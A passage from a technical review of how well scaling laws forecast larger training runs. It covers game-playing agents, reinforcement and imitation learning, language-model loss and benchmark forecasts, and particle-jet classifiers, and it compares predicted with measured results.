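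If networks learn positions in order of frequency, a small Oware network can learn little beyond the openings, while a large one goes on to learn thousands of endings. The measurements are consistent with this, since the larger networks predicted results more accurately than the smaller ones in endings but less accurately in openings. Accuracy in endings adds little strength, because so few moves are possible that the search can find the right one anyway. Mistakes in the opening do much more harm.

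The largest Oware network learned the openings at first, but its accuracy on them stopped improving and then declined later in training, while its accuracy on endings kept rising. Neumann and Gros suggest that this happened because the likely winner from an opening position changes as agents improve, whereas the result of a nearly finished game stays the same. Earlier research had found that changing targets can make some neurons inactive, which reduces a network's capacity. A large network might then settle into a state that suits the many endings and never relearn the openings.

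There are several reasons to treat this as a hypothesis:

- Removing all late positions from the training data does not fix the problem.
- The analysis leaves out positions that appeared only once, which are the majority of distinct positions.
- In Checkers, endings become common more gradually, and their effect on the frequency curve is hard to see.
- The comparison covers four games, two with the reversal and two without.

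Neumann and Gros had also offered a different explanation in 2022. Their Oware networks received the board as whole numbers (the seeds in each pit), while the Connect Four and Pentago networks received zeros and ones. Large networks had failed in the same way on a toy problem with fractional inputs. Neumann and Gros fixed that failure with a rule from AlphaGo Zero, under which a new network generates training games only after beating the current one. Neither paper reports trying the rule on Oware. Even if the rule worked there, that would not show which explanation is correct, because the rule would also reject a network that had forgotten its openings.

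According to Neumann and Gros, chess and Go do not narrow to a few endings in this way. A Go game usually finishes with many stones on the board, and a chess game can end in checkmate with many pieces left. Their explanation therefore gives no reason to expect the same reversal in those games.

### Whether small runs could have given a warning

The ratings from small runs did not indicate that larger networks would play worse. In the 2,000-step experiments, Oware followed a straight line across all the network sizes tested, with a steeper slope than Connect Four. Neumann and Gros also rated the agents with a second method that makes fewer assumptions than Elo. It showed the trend flattening slightly for larger networks, but most clearly in Connect Four, where larger networks did not go on to play worse. They warned that the trend would eventually break if researchers enlarged the networks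 without adjusting the training settings, but they could not say at what size or in which game.

Fitting a more flexible curve would not have helped predict the decline. Unlike a straight line, a broken power law can turn downwards, but Caballero and colleagues found that it needs data from near the break. Training large networks only briefly could also have been misleading, because the largest Oware network lost accuracy on openings only later in training.

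Counting how often each position occurred would have been more informative than fitting ratings. The exponent of the frequency curve was almost the same for small and large agents in each game, so games between small agents would probably have revealed Oware's unusual number of common endings. Small networks' errors in predicting the winner also jumped by up to a factor of ten at the rank where endings began to predominate. Someone who already knew the explanation could have marked Oware as risky for large networks. To forecast the size at which strength would start to fall, they would also have needed to know how many positions a network of a given size can learn, which the theory does not provide.

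Neumann and Gros developed the explanation after seeing the reversals. They have not used it to predict a reversal in a new game, which would be a much stronger test.

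## Single-player video games

Agents for Hex or Connect Four can play each other, and the Elo ratings calculated from their games rose smoothly with compute. A single-player video game provides only a score, and its designers decide what earns points. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, an agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 takes little more skill. The score can therefore rise slowly and then quickly as training continues, and a curve fitted to the slow part would not predict the rapid rise.

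### Compute as a measure of performance

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) measured performance in units of compute instead of using the uneven score directly. In reinforcement learning, an agent plays the game, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. An agent's "intrinsic performance" is the least compute needed to train an agent of any size, using the same method, to the same average score.

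Suppose it takes at least 100 units of compute to reach 10 points and at least 130 to reach 20 points. Agents with those scores have intrinsic performances of 100 and 130, so doubling the score counts as a 30% improvement. On a plot of intrinsic performance against compute, the compute frontier is a straight line by definition.

On this scale, a simple formula describes how performance depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of steps of play, E:

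I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E).

Here, I is the intrinsic performance and the other symbols are constants. The first term is the penalty for too small a network, and the second is the penalty for too little practice. Unlike the straight frontier, this formula could have failed to fit the data. Once the researchers left out the start of training, it fitted the learning curves for StarPilot, two similar games, a one-on-one version of the battle game Dota 2 and a toy digit-labelling task.

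The formula also gives the best network size for a compute budget C, which grows as C to the power 1/(1 + α_N/α_E). This exponent was between about 0.40 and 0.65 for StarPilot and the two similar games, and about 0.76 for Dota 2. With ten times the compute, the best network is 2.5 to 4.5 times larger for the first three games and nearly 6 times larger for Dota 2. Hilton and colleagues caution against relying on the exact exponents, partly because they did not tune a separate training run for each budget.

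To predict how well an agent will play, a forecaster has to convert intrinsic performance back into a score, and that conversion is known only up to the best score already reached. The best agent at a budget of 1,000 units has an intrinsic performance of 1,000 whatever its score, so the frontier would look just as straight if the score had almost stopped rising.

Hilton and colleagues can use this method to estimate how quickly a larger network would reach a score they have already seen, but they acknowledge that they cannot use it to extrapolate to unseen levels of performance. In StarPilot's hard mode, they calculated that an infinitely wide network would match their largest network's final score after about half as much play.

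Some games have a measure that changes smoothly without this conversion. In CoinRun, an agent either collects a coin or fails, and the ratio of failures to successes followed a power law in intrinsic performance. The exponent was −0.40 in easy mode, so an agent that fails one level in ten should fail about one in 24 with ten times the compute. In Dota 2, a two-player game, a rating similar to Elo worked until the agents became strong. The researchers suspected that the ratings were approaching a maximum but had too few results near it to estimate its value.

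Zheng and colleagues list this study, too, among those that did not validate their predictions at larger scale. The constants also differ greatly between tasks. For the best use of compute, a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit-labelling task, so researchers cannot use a fit from one game to set the training budget for another.

### Imitating a NetHack program

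An agent can also learn from recordings of another player. It learns to predict the player's next action, using the same cross-entropy loss as a language model. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to eight Atari games and to NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that generates a new dungeon for each game. The NetHack agents imitated AutoAscend, a program that plays by hand-written rules.

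They trained networks of ten sizes, from 200,000 to 200 million parameters, with budgets from 10^14 to 5 × 10^18 operations. For each budget they plotted loss against network size, fitted a parabola and took its lowest point as the best size. They did the same for the score, using the highest point. Saturating power laws in compute then described the best loss and the inverse of the best score. The score formula is

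R = 1 / (aC^(−γ) + b),

so as compute grows, the score approaches a ceiling of 1/b.

The researchers used these laws to choose the sizes of three larger agents, each predicted to be best for its amount of data, and then trained them. Training these networks takes roughly six operations per parameter per recorded step, which gives the extrapolation distances below.

| Quantity forecast | Parameters | Recorded steps | Compute relative to the largest fitted budget | Result |
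|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 138 million | 40 billion | 6.6 | Matched the forecast "almost perfectly" |
| Score | 32 million | 40 billion | 1.5 | Somewhat better than forecast |
| Score | 45 million | 55 billion | 3.0 | Somewhat better than forecast |

Tuyls and colleagues plotted the predicted and actual values but didn't list the numbers, so the size of each error is uncertain. They made the forecasts before training the agents but published both together. Their best agent scored 7,784 with one of NetHack's characters, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier agent trained only on recordings. AutoAscend averages about 17,000.

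The small agents trained at a constant learning rate, while the three larger ones used a schedule that lowers the rate over time, which had worked better in preliminary tests. Tuyls and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the better-than-expected scores. But the schedule should have improved the loss as well, so the predicted losses may have been slightly too low, with the better schedule making up the difference.

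The loss and score laws also gave different estimates of the best network size. For 40 billion recorded steps, the estimate from the loss law was more than four times as large as the one from the score law. The difference may be partly noise, because the fitted exponents for the best size (0.61 for loss and 0.51 for score) had overlapping confidence intervals, and a second fitting method gave about 0.6 for both.

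The recorded player's level is a natural ceiling for an agent that imitates it, as perfect play is in Hex. Agents reached that level in seven of the eight Atari games, so those games could not test a forecast of further improvement. Reaching it in the eighth, Space Invaders, would have required more compute. In NetHack, the fitted curve levels off well below AutoAscend's level, possibly because the agents lacked information that AutoAscend uses. Showing the network up to 4,096 past steps lowered the loss considerably, and so did including the character's inventory, which earlier studies had often left out. The fitted ceiling may therefore depend on the information the agent receives, just as the fitted floors for ImageNet depended on the training data.

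### Predicting the cost of a target score

Researchers can also avoid forecasting an uneven score by choosing a target score and predicting how much data and compute they need to reach it. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* for value-based reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to estimate the future reward from each possible action. Their 12 tasks involved controlling simulated bodies and a robot arm rather than playing video games, but they have the same problem of uneven scores.

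These agents store their experience and can train on it repeatedly. The number of training updates per new step of experience, σ, sets a trade-off, because more updates extract more from each step but use more compute. The experience needed to reach a target score was approximately

D = D_min × [1 + (k/σ)^a],

where D_min is the least that would suffice however many updates the agent made. For four tasks from the OpenAI Gym collection, k was 4.02 and a was 0.69. With one update per step, an agent needs about 3.6 times the minimum experience, compared with 1.6 times at eight updates and 1.4 times at sixteen. The best batch size shrinks as σ rises, which offsets some of the cost. Combining the two published fits, going from eight updates to sixteen saves about 15% of the experience and takes about 36% more compute.

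Rybkin and colleagues tested three kinds of extrapolation:

| Quantity predicted | Held-out cases |
|---|---|
| Experience and compute needed for a target score | The two values of σ that needed the most experience, or the two that needed the most compute |
| Best batch size and learning rate | σ = 0.5 and σ = 16, after a fit to values from 1 to 8 |
| Best σ for a combined budget of experience and compute | The two largest budgets, for scores of 700 and 800 on a scale from 0 to 1,000 |

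The predictions look close in the plots, but the paper does not quantify their error. For batch size and learning rate, the held-out values of σ were only a factor of two beyond the fitted range. Network size stayed fixed within each group of tasks, so these tests do not show whether results from small networks can predict those of large ones.

The third test comes closest to the problem a planner faces. It shows how to divide a larger budget between experience and compute, but doesn't predict a score. On DeepMind Control tasks, a tenfold larger budget lowers the best σ by a factor of about 3.4, so the agent should train less on each step and collect more new steps.

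The researchers also smoothed each learning curve so that it never fell, to find when an agent first reached the target. An agent that reached a target of 800 points and then got worse would still count as having reached it. This is reasonable for measuring how much training a score takes, but it hides instability that would matter to anyone using the final agent.

*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) added network size to the analysis and found that it changes the best batch size. When small networks trained on large batches, their value estimates became less accurate on experience held out from training. Large networks could use much bigger batches without this problem. A rule fitted on one small network would therefore give a poor batch size for a large one. Like the earlier study, this one extrapolates along a budget instead of the score,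 because the score may be unpredictable.

### Elo ratings without an opponent

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported a more direct test of whether small reinforcement-learning runs predict larger ones. They used StarPilot and Craftax, a game of exploring and fighting through several levels. To get a smoother measure than the score, they calculated Elo ratings, with random play set at zero. They ran every agent on the same 1,024 game instances and treated each instance as a match between two agents, which the higher score won and equal scores drew.

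These ratings rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. At the StarPilot rate, an agent with ten times another's compute would have an expected result of 0.80 against it.

The researchers fitted the lines to results at budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 operations. They then tested the lines at 10^18, where they trained several network sizes, and at 10^19, where they trained only the size given by their laws. The gains below are measured from the fitted line's value at 10^17.

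| Game and compute | Forecast Elo | Actual Elo | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 | 241 | 200 |
| StarPilot, 10^19 | 1,392 | 1,312 | 482 | 402 |
| Craftax, 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 | 224 | 269 |
| Craftax, 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 | 448 | 367 |

In both games, the agents achieved a little over 80% of the gain predicted by a hundredfold extrapolation. The 80-point shortfall means that an agent as strong as predicted would have an expected score of 0.61 against the actual agent.

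Performance on Craftax may have been starting to level off. At the recommended network size, the rating rose by only 123 points between 10^18 and 10^19, about half of what the line predicted. Another possible explanation is that the recommended size was wrong, which cannot be ruled out without results for other network sizes at 10^19.

The same study forecast training settings well. Batch sizes and learning rates predicted from budgets up to 10^16 gave scores within about 2% of the best found at 10^17. At 10^18, the predicted network used 31% too many operations per frame in StarPilot and 3% too many in Craftax. These errors lowered ratings by only 8 and 25 Elo points, respectively.

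Forecasts of the raw score were much worse. In StarPilot, a straight line fitted the average scores but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax it did not even fit the small runs, and its error at 10^18 was very large. Elo avoids much of this unevenness because it records only which agent scored higher, not by how much. For the same reason, an Elo forecast doesn't tell a planner what score to expect. The largest Craftax agent reached 54.0% on the game's benchmark, compared with a previous best of 20.6%, but the Elo line could not have predicted either figure. (The new agent also trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier one.)

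Craftax also broke the usual pattern in which larger budgets favour larger networks. The larger of two networks did better at 10^14 operations, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that this happened because agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting as they learned to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward and does not require fighting. Replacing one skill with another takes little extra capacity, so the smaller network would have gained more by training on more frames within the same budget. The agents' success rates at the two skills support this explanation.

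The Craftax fits for batch size and learning rate exclude the 10^14 runs. Someone who stopped at 3 × 10^14 could have concluded that larger networks were a waste of compute. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning may not follow scaling laws in every game, and they tested only one learning algorithm.

### Imitation compared with learning from reward

Scaling laws predicted the loss of the NetHack imitators more accurately than any other quantity in these studies. They also predicted the imitators' scores closely, but they could not predict the raw score in Craftax even at ten times the compute used for fitting. Imitation has the advantage that every network learns from the same fixed set of recordings. A reinforcement-learning agent creates its own data, which change as it improves. This can disturb a trend, as it did when the Craftax agents switched from fighting to exploring.

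However, the comparison is uneven because the imitation forecasts extrapolated by less than a factor of seven, while the Elo forecasts extrapolated by up to a factor of 100. The Elo forecasts may be just as accurate over a similarly short range. More flexible curves may also improve forecasts, and Caballero and colleagues report that their unified formula extrapolates reinforcement-learning results accurately.

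Planning a larger training run also takes more than a good forecast of imitation loss. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024) found smooth loss curves for agents imitating people in the video game *Bleeding Edge*, but it treats loss as an intermediate quantity rather than the end goal. The best split of compute between network size and data also depended on the network's design. With one design, the dataset should grow much faster than the network, while with another, the network should grow faster.

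Tuyls and colleagues published a forecast for reinforcement learning in NetHack that nobody appears to have tested. They trained agents with up to 10^17 operations and estimated what it would take to match the average human score of about 127,000. One fitting method gave a network of 4.4 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion steps of play, and the other gave 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion steps. Both would require about 5 × 10^23 operations, roughly five million times the largest budget in the fit. The forecast assumes that the raw score will keep rising smoothly over that range, but in Craftax a fit to the raw score failed within a tenfold extrapolation.

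## The record for language-model loss

Language-model developers have tested loss forecasts over longer extrapolations than any of the image studies did. Loss is the cross-entropy averaged over every token (a word or word fragment), so on a long text it can reflect improvements too small to change any benchmark answer.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known early forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a saturating power law to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, then predicted GPT-4's loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using partial results, and the final loss fell close to the curve. But OpenAI published the forecast only with the result, so outsiders cannot tell whether other forecasts failed.

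*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used scaling laws to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. Meta found the best model size at compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 operations and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25, 3,800 times the largest budget in the fit. The extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters. Meta trained a model with 405 billion, but this agreement doesn't test the law, because Meta used the law to choose the size. Meta's forecast for a multiple-choice science benchmark was a better test. It predicted the loss on the correct answers, converted that into accuracy and slightly underestimated the final score.

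### Forecasts made in public

Marin, an open project run by the non-profit Open Athena, publishes loss forecasts before its large runs finish. Its Delphi models follow a single recipe at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin registered its forecast for this model in advance, using 300 times less compute than the run, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

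The next forecasts were for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time. The actual loss was lower than forecast. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that it was within 1% of the forecast, so the loss must have been between about 2.23 and 2.25. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that a 67-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens also finished within 1% of its target.

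Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public forecast based on runs 300 times smaller. It calls the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. A worse result would therefore count against the curve, but those improvements could explain a better one. Hall reported in early September that the run was following its predictions, and it finished on 5 November. During training, the team changed the data mixture and lengthened the passages the model processes at once, so any difference between the final loss and the forecast reflects those changes as well as the accuracy of the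 curve.

Marin also chose designs that it expected to scale predictably. Dial explains that the evidence of stable training from the two earlier mixture-of-experts models would not have applied to a very different design. Test runs before the launch showed that small changes could make training unstable. With one version of the optimiser, the largest spikes in one part of the training signal were about 6 times the median. Raising one learning rate by 20% made them 60 times the median, and raising it by 40% made them 700 times. In other tests, leaving out a penalty on large outputs made the loss diverge during long training. A curve fitted to stable small runs does not predict such failures, so the accuracy of these forecasts depends on the engineering that prevented them.

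### Letting the value of data depend on model size

Many language-model forecasts use a formula named after Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. The formula assumes that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, found that this was wrong for their models and proposed a replacement called Farseer:

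L = U(N) + B(N) D^(−A(N)).

For a given model size, Farseer's formula is an ordinary saturating power law in data. The floor U, the coefficient B and the exponent A all change with model size, each following a curve with three constants. This gives Farseer nine constants, compared with Chinchilla's five. Fitting that many to a handful of runs would be risky, but the researchers trained about 1,000 models.

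The Farseer paper tested its formula on six held-out combinations of model size and data. The most distant was a 25.1-billion-parameter model, which the paper describes as more than ten times beyond the largest scale in the fit. Farseer's prediction for that model was off by 0.47%. Its average error over the six tests was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. Both formulas predicted bits per character, which is cross-entropy loss in different units.

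The error depended strongly on how far the fit was extrapolated. When Li and colleagues fitted Farseer to models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, its prediction for a 6.4-billion-parameter model was off by 0.60%. Including models of up to 5.4 billion parameters reduced the error to 0.06%. Farseer also predicted the loss of 3.2-billion-parameter models trained on a mix of English and Chinese to within 0.08%, so the formula works on more than one dataset. However, a similar formula from Videau and colleagues had a clear advantage on only one of two collections of runs.

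Repeated data causes a different problem, which also affected the image-text models. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mixtures that repeated the best documents many times. A power law fitted to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters underestimated the loss of larger ones. Their alternative treats each document as holding a limited amount of information. In its simplest version, a model that has seen a document T times has learned a share 1 − e^(−λT) of that information, where λ depends on the model's size. If λ is 0.5, the model learns 39% of the information on the first pass but only another 5% on the fifth.

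The full formula predicted the loss for models of up to 7 billion parameters and for new data mixtures with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%. The "loss" here comes from scores on five benchmarks, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Farseer's. Under the fitted law, doubling the information a model has learned lowers this loss by only 3%, so an error of 0.96% means misjudging that information by about 24%.

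### When the target is a benchmark score

Marin forecast the loss of the largest Delphi model to within 0.2%, but forecasts of its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were much further off. The model scored 25.9%. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a standard curve to the scores of Delphi models trained with up to 10^20 operations, and its forecast was 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10^22 operations, a tenth of the target's compute, reduced the error only to 12 points.

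The smaller models scored close to zero, and their scores hardly changed with scale, so the results gave almost no information about when scores would begin to rise. The researchers therefore made the benchmark easier. They showed the models part of a worked solution, showed them the solution with a random share of its words hidden, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence the choice of each token. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 operations upward scored above 7%.

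They then fitted accuracy as an S-shaped function of compute and the amount of help, and used the curve to forecast accuracy without help. When fitted to the same models of up to 10^20 operations, the version with the stronger model predicted the GSM8K score to within 3 points. Across several model families and harder benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

That comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the main results leave out cases in which every model already scored above zero without help, and those cases give a standard curve more useful data to fit. The researchers also had access to the larger models' scores when they chose the shape of the curve. Even so, missing by 3 points instead of 13 over a thousandfold increase in compute is a large improvement.

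Forecasts are better when the small models have already begun to improve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted

−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy and C is compute. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled Q so that guessing counts as zero. The formula produces an S-shaped curve. With α = 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, so accuracy might go from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%.

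They fitted runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, leaving out those less than five points above guessing, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Log-accuracy formula | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science questions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| HumanEval, programming | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 2.6 | 4.2 |
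| HellaSwag, completing a passage | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Average of all 12 benchmarks | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The errors vary widely around the average, and a small error in points can be a large share of the score on a difficult test. On LBPP, another programming benchmark, the log-accuracy formula was off by 1.5 points, which was 13% of the score.

Meta's two-step approach for Llama 3 takes advantage of the smooth trend in loss by predicting loss first and then converting it into accuracy. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used this approach, predicting the loss on each benchmark's answers from model size and data. Its small models used 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The average error was 6.9 points on four of the benchmarks that were harder to predict. Krajewski and colleagues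 found that their formula for predicting benchmark scores directly was more accurate than the two-step method on their own runs, and they argue that errors in the two steps compound.

Averaging may also discard useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no simple formula fits every benchmark and that one average loss hides differences between tokens. It instead uses a neural network to predict benchmark scores from the losses on individual tokens. OpenAI had seen a related problem with GPT-4. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the model's pass rate on HumanEval from models with a thousandth of the compute, but Krajewski and colleagues note that larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

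### Images and particle jets scored by loss

Language models could be easier to forecast because of some property of language, or because researchers usually score them by loss. Image models scored by loss help to separate these explanations. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan and colleagues trained transformers to generate images piece by piece, as a language model generates text. Cross-entropy loss followed a saturating power law, as it did for video and mathematics. They mostly fitted these curves to completed runs, so the results show that the curves were smooth, but not that anyone had forecast a larger model's loss.

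*Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (2024) extrapolated the loss of models that generate images by gradually removing noise. This loss is a squared error rather than a cross-entropy. A curve fitted to training budgets from 10^17 to 6 × 10^18 operations accurately predicted the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model trained with 10^21 operations, about 170 times the largest fitted budget.

Henighan and colleagues also found that when they fine-tuned their image generators to classify small ImageNet pictures, the error rate kept falling as a power law even where the generative loss was levelling off. This complicates the case for loss, because loss can flatten while accuracy is still improving smoothly.

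The most informative case comes from particle physics, because the model is a classifier. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained transformers to sort simulated jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, into 210 classes based on the particles in each jet. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 results from models trained with up to 3 × 10^18 operations, then trained five larger models.

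| Parameters | Compute relative to the largest fitted budget | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 4.7 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 |
| 35 million | 10 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 |
| 67 million | 19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 |
| 126 million | 37 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 |
| 397 million | 113 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 |

The largest error was 0.66%. The researchers made the forecasts before training the models, though they published the forecasts and results together. The fit could not determine the loss floor, which could have been anywhere from zero to about 0.2. This uncertainty hardly affected the forecasts over this range of extrapolation, because a higher floor came with a larger exponent for data. The five models made about 2.8 passes through the data, while the runs used for the fit made less than one, but this much repetition did no visible harm.

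An accurate loss forecast therefore does not require language or a generative model. This suggests that the choice of measure is an important part of the difference, although simulated jets are a favourable domain because data are plentiful and the labels come from the simulation. ImageNet's labels are much less reliable, and its plateau reflects that. A cleaner test would use the same small runs to forecast both the cross-entropy loss and the error rate of the same image classifiers.

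### What one percent of loss is worth

A 1% error in loss is not necessarily smaller than a one-point error in accuracy. The two have no common scale, partly because the total loss includes the irreducible loss.

One way to compare them is to ask how much compute each error represents. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.25 and a floor of 1.85, so that 0.40 is reducible. If researchers divide compute between parameters and data as the Chinchilla formula recommends, the reducible part falls with an exponent of αβ/(α + β). The original Chinchilla fit, as Uslu and colleagues quote it, had α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives 0.154. Lowering the loss by 1% means reducing 0.40 to 0.3775, and that takes

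(0.40/0.3775)^(1/0.154) ≈ 1.46

times as much compute. An error of 0.2%, like the one for Delphi, corresponds to about 8% more compute. These figures depend on the assumed floor. With a floor of 1.7, the 1% error would be worth 31% more compute instead of 46%.

For OpenCLIP, with an error rate of 22% and an exponent of 0.11, gaining one point of accuracy takes about 1.5 times as much compute, nearly the same increase as a 1% reduction in loss requires. This similarity doesn't hold for the largest fine-tuned vision transformers. The 2021 formula puts their error floor less than a point below the error they had already reached, so by that formula no amount of compute would gain them a full point.

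The other way is to compare the predicted gain with the actual one. Besides the forecast and the result, this requires the loss of the best run in the fit, which the headline percentages for Farseer and Delphi leave out. For the jet classifiers, that loss can be estimated from the published constants. At the largest fitted budget, a model making one pass through the data would have about 10 million parameters, and the formula gives it a loss of 0.834. From there, the law predicted a fall of 0.077 for the largest model, and the loss fell by 0.076. The model achieved about 98% of the predicted gain, compared with half for OpenCLIP's g/14.

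But g/14 used only 1.5 times the compute of the best model in its fit, while the largest jet classifier used 113 times. Over short steps, the physics law looks much less reliable. The loss fell by twice the predicted amount from 16 to 35 million parameters, by 57% of it from 35 to 67 million, and by 77% from 126 to 397 million. Each step roughly doubled or tripled the compute, and the predicted changes were less than 0.01, so small differences between runs could account for much of the variation.

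A fair comparison between language and image forecasts would need the same extrapolation distance for both, and repeated training runs to measure how much results vary by chance. Repeating the largest runs takes a lot of compute. Delphi has three models with different random seeds at each smaller compute budget, but only one at 10^23 operations.
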